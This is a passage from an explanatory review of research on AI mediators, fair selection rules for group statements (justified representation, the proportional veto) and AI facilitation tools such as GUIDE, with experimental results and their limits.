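Tessler and colleagues tested the third possibility, again with embeddings. They took two opposite answers to a question, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory", and used the difference between their embeddings to define a line from one position to the other. They could then place every opinion and group statement on this line. A statement would count as biased towards an answer if it leaned further that way than its group's opinions warranted. Group statements usually fell between the opinions they drew on.

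The researchers then looked for a relationship between bias in the statements and changes in people's stances, and detected none. If the model's biased statements had been swaying groups, people should have moved further in the direction of the bias when the bias was larger.

This null result does not rule out that slanted wording caused some of the movement. The average movement was only about one person in 25, so even if slanted wording had caused a fair part of it, the effect would have been hard to detect among the other variation in people's answers. Placing a paragraph on a line is also imprecise, and measurement errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

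A constant bias would be even harder to detect. If the model favoured universal childcare by the same amount in every group, there would be no more-slanted and less-slanted statements to compare, even though the bias might have moved every group's views. The result would look the same as a common shift, so the test is much better at detecting bias that varies between groups.

The line also shows only how far a statement leans toward yes or no. The model can change what people talk about without changing that lean, either by adding a proposal, like the one about turnout in the compulsory voting group, or by dropping an argument without saying so. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and most of the time they felt they had affected the outcome. This is reassuring about how the process felt, but people can report only the influence they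 notice.

The test covered one system whose developers were trying to make it fair, so the test could not show what a mediator would do if someone who wanted a particular result controlled it.

### Mass participation, equality and real deliberation

In January 2026, in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker, Summerfield and others set out what they think these results could mean for democracy. They begin from a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin calls the trilemma of democratic reform. A good process should include as many people as possible, give each of them an equal say, and have them consider the matter carefully. Existing methods tend to manage two of the three:

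- A large-scale vote includes nearly everyone and counts them equally, but nobody has to think or listen first.
- An online forum lets large numbers of people argue, but organised or well-resourced groups can dominate it.
- A citizens' assembly or deliberative poll gives a balanced sample of people time, information and an equal chance to speak, but it leaves everyone else out.

Doing all three by hand can take a very long time. The essay describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The process took 20 years and produced a widely praised formula with ten variables.

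The researchers argue that an AI mediator could ease the conflict by removing the limit on the number of participants, since people can all write to a model at once instead of taking turns to speak. They also argue that people who attend an assembly gain understanding and perhaps some sympathy for one another, while its decisions may affect millions who were not there. A less intensive process that includes many more of those people could be worth having even if each participant gets less out of it.

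They base their case for equality on the system's design. In a meeting, the most confident and talkative people have the most influence, though nobody chose that rule. The Habermas Machine uses an openly stated voting rule that outsiders can inspect. To make the predicted votes more reliable, the researchers suggest that the system could track its uncertainty about each person instead of making one best guess, and ask that person a question when the uncertainty is high. They also want the drafts to cover the range of views in the group. The original system's only step to ensure this was removing exact duplicates.

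Deliberation is the weakest part of the case, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They designed the Habermas Machine to combine opinions fairly, and chose not to address whether those opinions were well informed. They propose that an AI could answer participants' factual questions, challenge their assumptions or help them put their views into words before the group stage. This might leave participants better prepared and reduce the disadvantage for those who find writing difficult.

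But a system that briefs and coaches every participant has far more opportunity to influence them than one that only summarises what they wrote. The researchers warn of a fine line between improving a discussion and "cooking the books", and note that one-to-one coaching builds a rapport that carries its own risk of manipulation. Trying to supply the missing deliberation could therefore weaken the equality that the voting rule is meant to protect. The bias test in the 2024 experiments did not cover briefing or coaching.

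The experiments support the argument for participation only indirectly. They show that the method is quick and works in small groups, but the proposal to combine many small groups into larger ones remains untested. Nothing the participants agreed to became policy. The researchers ask whether people would still take part in good faith if it did, since the system relies on them to write what they think. Someone who expected the statement to decide a school closure or a tax would have a reason to exaggerate, and might learn over several rounds which exaggerations worked.

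## The case for selection rules that guarantee each faction a say

The Habermas Machine's first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but only on average. Nothing in the procedure prevented the statement for any single group from leaving out the dissenters' views. Some researchers, including Sara Fish, Paul Gölz, David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, want a selection rule with a mathematical proof that every faction above a certain size will have a say in the result, whatever the topic and whoever takes part. Parkes also co-wrote the Habermas Machine paper.

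In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the Schulze method, the voting rule inside the Habermas Machine, because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. The mean rule can also override someone who objects strongly, while the minimum rule would let a single resident decide the outcome in a town of 10,000. The researchers want a faction's protection to grow with its size. A group can publish several statements that together cover every sizeable faction, or choose one statement that no faction is entitled to veto.

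### The model predicts and writes, and a rule decides

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) call their approach *Generative Social Choice*. Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, and its usual methods need a fixed list of options. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, people could vote only to stay or leave, so an arrangement in between could not win even if more people supported it. A language model can write new options and predict how people would rate them, as the reward models in DeepMind's systems do.

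The researchers use the model to answer only two kinds of query. A "discriminative query" asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. A "generative query" asks for a new statement that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. A voting rule then selects which statements to publish. The researchers first prove that the rule is fair if the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, and then measure how well a real model answers them. Better models make the assumption of perfect answers more realistic, and the proof doesn't have to change.

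### What a bloc of 20 can claim

Suppose a slate of five statements has to represent 100 people. Each statement then stands for 20 of them, so any 20 people who would all approve of the same statement have a claim to a place on the slate. This is the idea behind justified representation, a standard social choice theorists developed for electing committees. With n people and k statements, a slate meets the standard if every group of at least n/k people who all approve of some statement in common includes at least one person who approves of something on the slate. In *Generative Social Choice*, the common statement can be anything someone could write, including statements nobody has proposed.

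The standard asks for very little. If 60 of the 100 people hold one view and 40 hold the opposite view, a slate with one statement for the 60 and four for the 40 would pass. Fish and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, called balanced justified representation, which assigns each person to one statement and each statement to an equal number of people. A slate fails if, however people are assigned, there is a group, a missing statement and a rating θ for which all of the following hold:

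- the group contains at least n/k people;
- everyone in the group would rate the missing statement at θ or higher;
- everyone in the group rates their assigned statement below θ.

The lopsided slate fails this test. Its one statement for the larger group can cover only 20 of that group's 60 members, and the remaining 40 must take statements they reject. A slate with three statements for the larger group and two for the smaller one passes.

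The balanced version also favours specific statements over vague ones. Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent two people. Each person has a tailored statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are two general statements that both people rate 2. Some older standards add up each person's ratings for the whole slate, so they select the two general statements, which give each person a total of 4 rather than 3. Balanced justified representation requires the two tailored ones.

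Even this stricter guarantee leaves some people out. The rule guarantees nothing to a bloc of 19. In a larger bloc, up to 19 people can end up with a statement they like less than another that the whole bloc would have accepted. That is under a third of a bloc of 60, but in a bloc of 20 it could be everyone except one person.

### Filling the slate

For 100 people and five statements, the selection rule works as follows:

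1. The model looks for the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the 100 people.
2. The rule adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and removes them from the pool.
3. The process repeats with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all have rated some missing statement at least 5, but all ended up with statements they rate below 5. At the start of the first round that removed any of them, all 20 were still in the pool, so the missing statement was available and its 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The rule chose the statement with the highest 20th-highest rating, so everyone it removed in that round rated the chosen statement at least 5. At least one of the 20 was among those removed, which contradicts the assumption that they all ended up with statements they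 rate below 5.

The last 20 people may have little in common except that the earlier statements suited others better. The rule assigns them the statement with the highest minimum rating among them, but that minimum might not be high.

In its basic form, the process also requires the model to read everyone's views at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can read only an eighth of the participants at a time, no method can guarantee fairness in every case without an impractical number of queries. But the proof relies on contrived cases, in which almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. If real opinions have more structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size needed doesn't depend on the size of the population. The sample size does grow with the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate, so doubling the slate could require samples 16 times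 as large.

### Two pilots in the United States

Fish and colleagues tried the process in November 2023 with funding from OpenAI. They asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write and rate the candidate statements. Four of the five statements on the final slate were about privacy and users' control over their data. The fifth was that a chatbot should never give false or misleading information.

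A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the slate, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to best fit the ratings. Seventy-five said their statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly". Of the other seven, four didn't trust companies to respect privacy choices, and three thought the advantages of using all the data outweighed the risks. Both groups were far too small to be guaranteed a statement.

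The 93% figure is encouraging, but the topic made it fairly easy to achieve. People agreed more than the researchers expected, and four of the five statements made similar points, so the rule had few opposing factions to protect. A later version of the paper, from August 2024, describes a harder test on abortion, in which 84 of 100 people said a statement on the slate captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels.

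The abortion study also measured how well the newer GPT-4o could predict people's ratings. The model used each person's written answers and ratings of four statements to predict their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

Writing the statements was harder. When the researchers had earlier asked GPT-4 to write for a large and varied set of people, its statements tended to be bland. GPT-4o could write well for people who already agreed but had difficulty identifying them, so the researchers used standard clustering methods to find like-minded groups and had the model write for each one.

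Like the Habermas Machine's simulated election, the rule is only as fair as the predictions it uses. As a safeguard for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants propose their own statements and vote on them alongside the model's slate. The group would adopt the slate only if none of these proposals revealed a faction with an unmet claim.

### PROSE and the cost of errors

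Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, limit the slate's total word count instead of fixing the number of statements. Their system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), can work from any text that people have written. With 80 people and a 160-word limit, each person is entitled to two words, so a group of 40 with a shared view can claim 80. If nine people in ten hold one opinion, about nine tenths of the text should express it.

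They also work out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings are never off by more than β points, and the statements it writes fall up to δ points short of the rating it was aiming for. A faction then has a guaranteed claim only if some other statement would beat its members' assigned ones by more than 2β + δ points. If the model also finds statements with only a fraction γ of the support that the best ones would have, the faction must be 1/γ times as large to have a claim. With γ at 0.8, for example, it must be 25% larger. (A similar factor allows for the model's habit of writing fewer words than the limit permits.)

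These limits must hold for every person and every statement, so an average error of 0.93 points is little help in judging the guarantee. If even one prediction could be off by three points, 2β would be 6, the full range of a seven-point scale, and the guarantee would be meaningless. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other method can reduce the 2β + δ term in the worst case. In their simulations with random errors, the slates were much fairer than in the worst case.

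The researchers tested PROSE with GPT-4o on three sets of patients' reviews of medicines and one set of suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On all four, PROSE had a higher average rating than each of four simpler methods, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. The researchers also checked each slate against 100 other statements that PROSE had considered. PROSE didn't deliver the exact guarantee, since 5% to 19% of these statements revealed a faction with an unmet claim against its slates, but it was fairer than the simpler methods, for which the figure was 13% to 68%.

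GPT-4o rated these slates on behalf of the patients and residents, none of whom rated any themselves. It predicted their ratings with a different and more expensive method than the one PROSE uses. The two methods' predictions correlated only weakly, although both were supposed to estimate the same people's preferences. At least one method must therefore predict those preferences poorly, and the experiment can't show which.

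### A veto in proportion to size

A slate is little help to neighbours who have to sign a single letter. For a single statement, Chooi and colleagues turn to the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The idea is to let a coalition veto a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. They adapt it to the endless supply of statements a model could write. A coalition T, out of n voters, blocks a statement a if there is a set S of alternatives such that:

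- every member of T prefers every alternative in S to a; and
- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

Here |T| is the number of people in the coalition, μ(S) is the probability that a newly generated statement belongs to S, and ε is an allowance that makes blocking harder. The veto core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. When ε is zero, a bloc of 40% can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 60% of the possible alternatives to it.

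Suppose 60 people in 100 support a sugar tax and 40 oppose it. The model's drafts are spread evenly along a scale from 0, for no tax, to 100, for a very heavy one. Opponents always prefer a lower number and supporters a higher one. The opponents can block a draft if they all prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it, so they can block every draft above 60. For the supporters, a larger group, the threshold is 40%, so they can block every draft below 60. Only the draft at 60 survives, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the one at 100.

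The result depends on which drafts the model tends to write. If most of them favoured a heavy tax, the surviving draft would still be 60% of the way through the pile, but it would favour a heavier tax than it otherwise would. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must broadly accept the source of the drafts. One of their suggestions is to pick voters at random and have the model write a statement from each one's point of view.

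They also argue that counting similar drafts separately can protect minorities. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, the Schulze method treats the 99 as a single option and the insulting one wins. Under the proportional veto, the minority can block the insulting draft because its members prefer 99% of the drafts to it.

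### Finding a statement that nobody can block

To find such a statement, the model writes many drafts. A randomly chosen voter then eliminates the draft they like least, and new random voters do the same until one draft is left.

The number of drafts depends on ε and on how certain the organisers want to be, but not on the number of voters. With ε at 0.1, organisers who want to be 95% sure of getting a statement that nobody can block would need about 10,800 drafts and almost as many answers, according to the formula. The Habermas Machine uses 16 drafts. Nobody could read thousands of drafts to find the worst one, so in practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, or voters would have to compare drafts two at a time.

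Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The numbers of drafts and answers must both grow in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε roughly quadruples both. The difficult cases are close contests, where the right choice depends on whether slightly more or slightly less than half of the voters prefer one statement. Telling which is like testing whether a coin is very slightly biased, which takes many tosses. Producing a suitable statement is much easier than recognising it, since about 30 drafts give a 95% chance that at least one qualifies at ε = 0.1.

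### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues also tested a veto rule with fewer voters and statements. For each of six political topics, they had the model gpt-5-mini play 100 invented Americans, write a statement for each one and rank all 100 statements from each one's point of view. They gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They then calculated each winner's critical ε, the smallest allowance at which no coalition among all 100 voters could block it, so a lower value is better.

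On abortion, the veto rule's winners averaged 0.0008, where lower is better. The average was 0.0075 for the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, and 0.0108 for the Schulze method. Choosing the statement with the most first places gave an average of 0.0865, which was worse than picking one at random.

The test favored the veto rule, because it measured what that rule was designed to achieve. The Schulze method's score was more than ten times as high, but it was still a small allowance of about one percentage point. In these simulations, its winner was usually close to one that nobody could block. The case against the Schulze method therefore rests mainly on exceptional groups, whose results the average hides.

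The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself. It did quite well on abortion when the simulated voters came from the whole population, but badly when they were all conservatives:

| Average critical ε on abortion | All voters | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
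| GPT, given the statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because developers train such models to suit the general population. The model may therefore write something the country as a whole could accept, even when the voters it is writing for are quite different. Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped, but the veto rule still did far better. The effect was largest on abortion, while on some other topics the model did well with conservative voters once it had their descriptions. Since a language model simulated all the voters, the experiment can't show how real conservatives would have reacted.

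In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out that the veto core, which keeps only options that nobody can block, can reject options that almost everyone approves of and leave one that nobody approves of. Suppose five people are choosing among six drafts. Each of the first five drafts is a different member's last choice but is acceptable to the other four. Everyone ranks the sixth draft second from last and finds it unacceptable. If each member can veto their last choice, only the sixth draft survives. Dong and colleagues propose a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of it. They designed it for deciding which options a society should permit, but the same change would help when choosing a group statement.

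### Bridging-based ranking

Organisers of large online consultations usually rely on a simpler method called bridging-based ranking, which favours statements supported by people who normally disagree. The best-known early example is Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Polis sorts participants into clusters by their votes and highlights statements with support in every cluster. Organisers have used it for national policymaking in Taiwan and elsewhere. An Australian policy forum called YourView used the idea in 2012, before Polis adopted it independently, according to Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*.

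One common version scores each statement by its support in the camp that likes it least. This is the minimum rule applied to camps instead of individuals. A statement with 60% support in each camp ranks above one with 95% support in one camp and 40% in the other.

The social network X uses a different version for Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. X estimates each note's political slant from the pattern of votes, and separately estimates how much of the note's appeal isn't explained by slant. It publishes notes that appeal to people on both sides.

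Bridging can still leave large groups without any comment they like. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, in which a website picks three comments for six users. The three comments with the broadest cross-party support all appeal to the same two moderates. The two users on the left both like another comment, and the two on the right both like a different one. Neither comment is picked, even though each pair makes up a third of the audience.

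One proposal is to consider only sets of comments that meet justified representation, and to choose the set with the highest total bridging score. In a test on comments about campus protests, this gave more users at least one comment they approved of, with no serious loss on other measures of quality. The rule also doesn't require specifying in advance which camps matter, because any large enough group that agrees on a comment is entitled to representation.

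### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used bridging during a war. Between April and July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, to look for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three separate groups. Each group first held its own dialogue, partly to build trust, and then all three held a joint one.

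In each dialogue, participants answered questions anonymously and voted on some of one another's answers, and software predicted the missing votes. The researchers used both kinds of bridging score to select answers with support across the relevant divides. A GPT-4 model condensed these into short statements, and language experts and representatives of each side reviewed the wording. Finally, participants voted on every statement, and no AI was involved in the count. A mistaken prediction or a distorted summary could therefore put a statement that lacked support on the list, but it couldn't make that statement appear to have support.

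About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue, which produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. At least 90% of each group agreed with every demand, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. For the messages, the lowest support in any group ranged from 84% for ending occupation and settlement expansion to 96% for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

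Konya and colleagues warn that bridging tends to favour vague statements, because people on opposite sides can more easily agree on an abstract principle than on a specific measure. Several of the ten statements are vague in this way, such as the call to condemn violence and promote human dignity. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages is much more concrete, but even it doesn't specify the terms.

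The participants had chosen to take part and already worked for peace, so the figures don't show how many Israelis or Palestinians in general would agree. There was also no comparison group, and these people might have endorsed much the same statements if a committee had written them. Konya and colleagues say, however, that such drafting can take months and that the model reduced it to a few hours. They suggest that a future project could recruit a varied group to develop the statements, then have representative samples of both populations, including people in refugee camps and rural areas, hold the final vote by telephone and in person.

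## The case for helping people talk and leaving the agreement to them

Selection rules can stop a bad statement from winning, but a model still writes the statements. Supporters of facilitation would rather have people write them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have already said from AI that generates statements of agreement, which they think risks replacing deliberation. People who argue with one another have to justify their views, may come to understand their opponents and sometimes change their minds. A group can endorse a well-drafted paragraph without doing any of this. Enríquez and colleagues think the learning that comes from arguing is what makes an agreement valuable and, in the end, binding.

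Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that a group has no settled will that a better method could uncover. What people say they want depends on how someone asks them and on what they have heard and thought about so far. Revel and Pénigaud would use models to help people form their preferences. They compare a model's summary of public opinion to a compass, which can suggest a direction but shouldn't fix the route. If they are right, a mediator that collects opinions before anyone has talked is working from views that a conversation might have changed.

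The line between helping and deciding is hard to draw exactly. Enríquez and colleagues welcome models that summarise thousands of comments, but a model that summarises must choose what to leave out. They are firmer that developers should not aim to satisfy users, because that encourages sycophancy. They accept that deliberation is slow, and would use AI to make information easier to access but not to hurry people through their disagreements.

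### Rewording messages before people send them

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT. In October 2022, the researchers recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired each with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation for an online chat. In a random selection of the chats, one person in the pair had a GPT-3 assistant. It made suggestions at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, whatever the message's tone. Each time, it offered three rewordings: one restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was just more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

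The assistant mainly benefited the user's conversation partner. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on measures such as feeling understood and respected. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect their political opponents in general, and about 6 points more willing when the chat ran to its full length. The people using the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, though they too became more willing to respect opponents. Neither person's views on guns changed more than in ordinary chats.

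Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length, so the six-point figure applies only to people who were willing to keep talking. The researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the participants themselves, since partners felt better understood partly because of sentences that GPT-3 wrote. The senders approved those sentences and may well have meant them, but such an assistant can also make people seem more attentive than they are.

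### Preparing people before they meet

A model can also help before the discussion and then stay out of it. Revel and Pénigaud proposed a tool called an AI Reflector, which would question people about their views and then summarise everyone's answers. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) tested the questioning part on 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Revel is an author of both papers. Each group considered one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid to work or study, or letting police use live facial recognition.

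Everyone read a short briefing, then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to similar questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked people what lay behind their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to keep its replies to two or three sentences, and not to praise anyone's position or try to make it less extreme. The groups then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with no AI present.

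The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate debates on criteria such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for compromises. Groups that talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. These are small to moderate effects. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, where 50% would mean no difference. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference to the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

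In groups whose members disagreed at the start, the gain over the video was 0.38 standard deviations. In the other groups it was close to zero, but there were only 88 of them across the three conditions, and the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain of 0.38. The experiment therefore doesn't show that preparation is useless when people already agree.

A bigger uncertainty is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, was both the chatbot and the rater of the discussions. People who had spent seven minutes talking to it may have picked up habits that it rates highly. A second Google model gave similar scores, and on 89 messages the human raters' totals correlated fairly strongly with Gemma's, at 0.70. But the human and model scores for respect towards the groups a policy affects were almost unrelated. None of the index's seven parts showed a significant improvement over the video when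 taken separately.

The chatbot affected when people changed their views more than how much they changed them. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of those using it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those reflecting alone and 17.4% of those watching the video. By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by an average of about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, and the direction did not differ between conditions. This offers some reassurance that the chatbot did not steer people toward one side, at least on these three policies. Chatbot users had also shown more empathy for opponents, but that difference mostly disappeared after the discussion, perhaps because the other participants had by then met some real opponents.

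### Joining the discussion

Some tools contribute while people are talking. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried one at a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and were already keen on the subject. The tool transcribed their conversation, invented people their proposals might affect, and wrote objections from those people's points of view. One of these invented people, a small-business owner, complained that the students had ignored economic realities. Some groups then added questions about small businesses to their list for a panel of experts.

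The students said the tool had raised perspectives they had missed, though they found some of its questions too general. The study had no comparison group, and the students had taken part in other discussions that day, so their increased empathy may have had other causes. One student feared that such a tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The tool also goes further than asking questions, since the model supplies arguments that nobody in the room has made.

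A facilitator can do ordinary things, such as inviting a quiet person to speak or asking for information the group has overlooked. This may help when a decision has a right answer. In a hiring task, 56.5% of groups with a model facilitator chose the correct candidate, compared with 32.6% of groups without one (*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, 2026). Training a model to do this well in many kinds of conversation is difficult.

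### Why good facilitation is hard to score

Members can read a mediator's statement and rate it. A facilitator's remark is harder to rate because it matters mostly for what people say next, and nobody can rerun the conversation without the remark to see the difference. A facilitator can also decide to stay silent, which leaves members nothing to rate.

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, found three definitions of a needed intervention in earlier research, each with its own flaw:

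- A facilitator should step in just before a discussion would break down. Requests for arbitration on Wikipedia make breakdowns easy to find, but successful interventions prevent them and so never appear in the data.
- A facilitator should step in when a professional would. This counts routine remarks, such as thanking a speaker, and most online discussions have no professional to copy.
- A facilitator should step in when observers agree that it is necessary. Observers often disagree, sometimes because they are paying attention to different parts of the conversation.

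The researchers asked ten specialists, recruited for their experience in analysing language, to judge 721 excerpts from discussions. Most preferred not to intervene in most cases. Six openly available models chose to intervene much more often, frequently to encourage people when the specialists saw no need. All six models are now old, and newer ones may intervene less. The researchers also trained a small model to predict when real facilitators had spoken. When it predicted an intervention, it was right only 32% to 42% of the time, depending on the collection of discussions.

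People and models were both better at recognising when a facilitator should stay silent than when one should speak. Training a model on such judgements will probably teach it restraint more reliably than useful intervention.

### How GUIDE learns from conversations

The most developed attempt so far is GUIDE, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published in October 2026 (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, *Learning to GUIDE the Group*). GUIDE changes a playbook of written rules in the facilitator model's prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The playbook starts empty, and people can read every rule added to it.

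To collect material, the researchers recruited 432 people in 144 groups of three. Each group held three text conversations. In one, the group discussed a policy without having to agree. In another, it had to choose unanimously which charity would receive $3. The third was a negotiation over real money, in which participants A and B could share $9, A and C $7, B and C $5, or all three $10. A model facilitated every conversation using an "expert prompt", the paper's term for a prompt that the researchers had written for that task and refined in pilot studies. After each conversation, participants rated how safe and heard they had felt, how much friction there had been and how useful the facilitator was, and gave their reasons.

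The researchers used 306 of the conversations for learning, 39 for checking changes during learning and 87 for the final test. They kept each group's three conversations together, so the system could not learn about a group and then meet it again in the test. Learning took 30 rounds, each with these steps:

1. A model reads ten of the learning conversations, with the participants' ratings, comments and results, and draws lessons about what helped. It never sees the expert prompts.
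2. A model acting as curator turns the lessons into small edits. It can add, change, merge or delete rules.
3. The facilitator model takes up sampled moments from the checking conversations, once with the old playbook and once with the new. Each time it decides whether to speak, writes any message and cites the rules it relied on.
4. A judge model compares the two actions without knowing which playbook produced which.
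5. Another model gives the cited rules credit or blame, and the system removes those with bad records.
6. A further model looks for mistakes that recur where the new playbook lost, and passes its lessons to the curator for the next round.

The judge's standards therefore matter a great deal. The researchers compared the judge with 20 people, who cast 200 votes on 50 moments. The first version's agreement with the majority vote was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Learning from this version produced a rule that the facilitator must speak after a fixed number of turns, which none of the people had wanted.

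The revised judge must identify the state of the conversation, such as productive, confused, stalled or settled, and quote evidence for it before scoring the facilitator's actions. It must also mark down certain faults however good the rest of the message is. For instance, a message that misdescribes the discussion can score no more than 2 out of 5 for content. These changes raised kappa to 0.70. The researchers appear to have measured this on the same 50 moments they had studied while revising the judge, so its agreement on new cases could be lower. The people also agreed with one another only 47% of the time, so even a well-calibrated judge would be imitating raters who often disagreed.

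### Giving credit to single rules

The judge compares whole actions, but the facilitator may cite several rules for one action. Giving every cited rule the same verdict would be simplest, but even a sound rule for handling angry exchanges would then get a bad record, because such exchanges often go badly.

GUIDE has a model read the judge's reasons and label each cited rule separately. A rule is labeled helpful if it produced what the judge liked, harmful if it produced what the judge disliked, and neutral if it made no real difference. In one set of 38 citations, giving each cited rule the overall verdict would have counted against the rule in 27 cases, compared with 5 when rules were labeled separately.

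Suppose a rule has h helpful labels and b harmful ones, and the facilitator has cited it n times in total. The system removes the rule if all of the following hold:

- h + b ≥ 5
- b > h
- b / n ≥ 0.3

The system would drop a rule with 20 citations if 2 were helpful, 7 harmful and the rest neutral, because 35% were harmful. If the rule had 30 citations, with the same number helpful and harmful, it would stay, because only 23% would be harmful. The system also drops any rule that the facilitator hasn't cited for five rounds in a row.

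The final playbook has 53 rules. Many are more exact versions of advice in the expert prompts. For example, the expert prompts told the facilitator not to disrupt a productive discussion, while the playbook tells it to stay silent when messages are arriving less than 20 seconds apart. Other rules tell it to ask one question at a time, or to invite a quiet member to respond to a particular point. The playbook also covers what to do when someone leaves midway, which the expert prompts did not.

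### What winning the judge's approval means

In the final test, the judge compared the playbook with the expert prompts at 736 moments from the 87 unseen conversations. Counting ties as half a win, the playbook's win rate was 61.4%, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The paper's count of 274 outright wins implies about 356 ties (nearly half the comparisons) and 106 losses.

Much of the advantage came from saying less. Liu and colleagues take the 66.9% win rate when the expert prompt had produced a message as evidence of better interventions. But 134 of the 274 wins came from rules about staying silent or waiting, mostly in cases where the expert prompt had produced a message and the judge preferred silence.

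The judge that had guided the learning also scored the test, so the test measured how well the playbook had learned to satisfy that judge. At each moment, the judge read the conversation so far and the proposed action, but nobody could see how the group would have responded. Learning from the judge alone did almost as well as learning from both the judge and the human conversations, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge they can't show that the human conversations improved the result on this measure, though the measure favours a system that learns only from the judge.

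### GUIDE in live conversations

Liu and colleagues then gave the playbook to a facilitator working with 462 new people in 154 groups. The groups held 462 conversations on the same three tasks. The facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns and used 29.0% fewer words than with the expert prompts. Participants' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and they felt very slightly more comfortable speaking.

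| Result | Expert prompts | Learned playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Groups agreeing on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Groups agreeing on who would share the money | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Negotiated deals with valid sums | 84.6% | 76.8% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the playbook preserved the task outcomes, though there is no evidence that it improved them. With about 150 groups on each side, the results for the charity task are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 3. In the negotiation, deals that left part of the money unallocated rose from 3 in 130 to 12 in 138. That difference could be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested, but the facilitator's restraint is a plausible cause. The facilitator rarely followed the playbook's rule about checking the sums.

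The researchers compared the new conversations with ones they had collected earlier instead of randomly assigning people to the two facilitators, so differences between the participants could explain some of the results. The new participants began with a lower opinion of AI facilitators and afterwards gave theirs lower ratings. Adjusting for initial attitudes removed most of the gap, but in one of two analyses the new participants still found their facilitator significantly less helpful to the group's productivity. People who had started out enthusiastic and ended up dissatisfied tended to be in conversations where the facilitator had said less.

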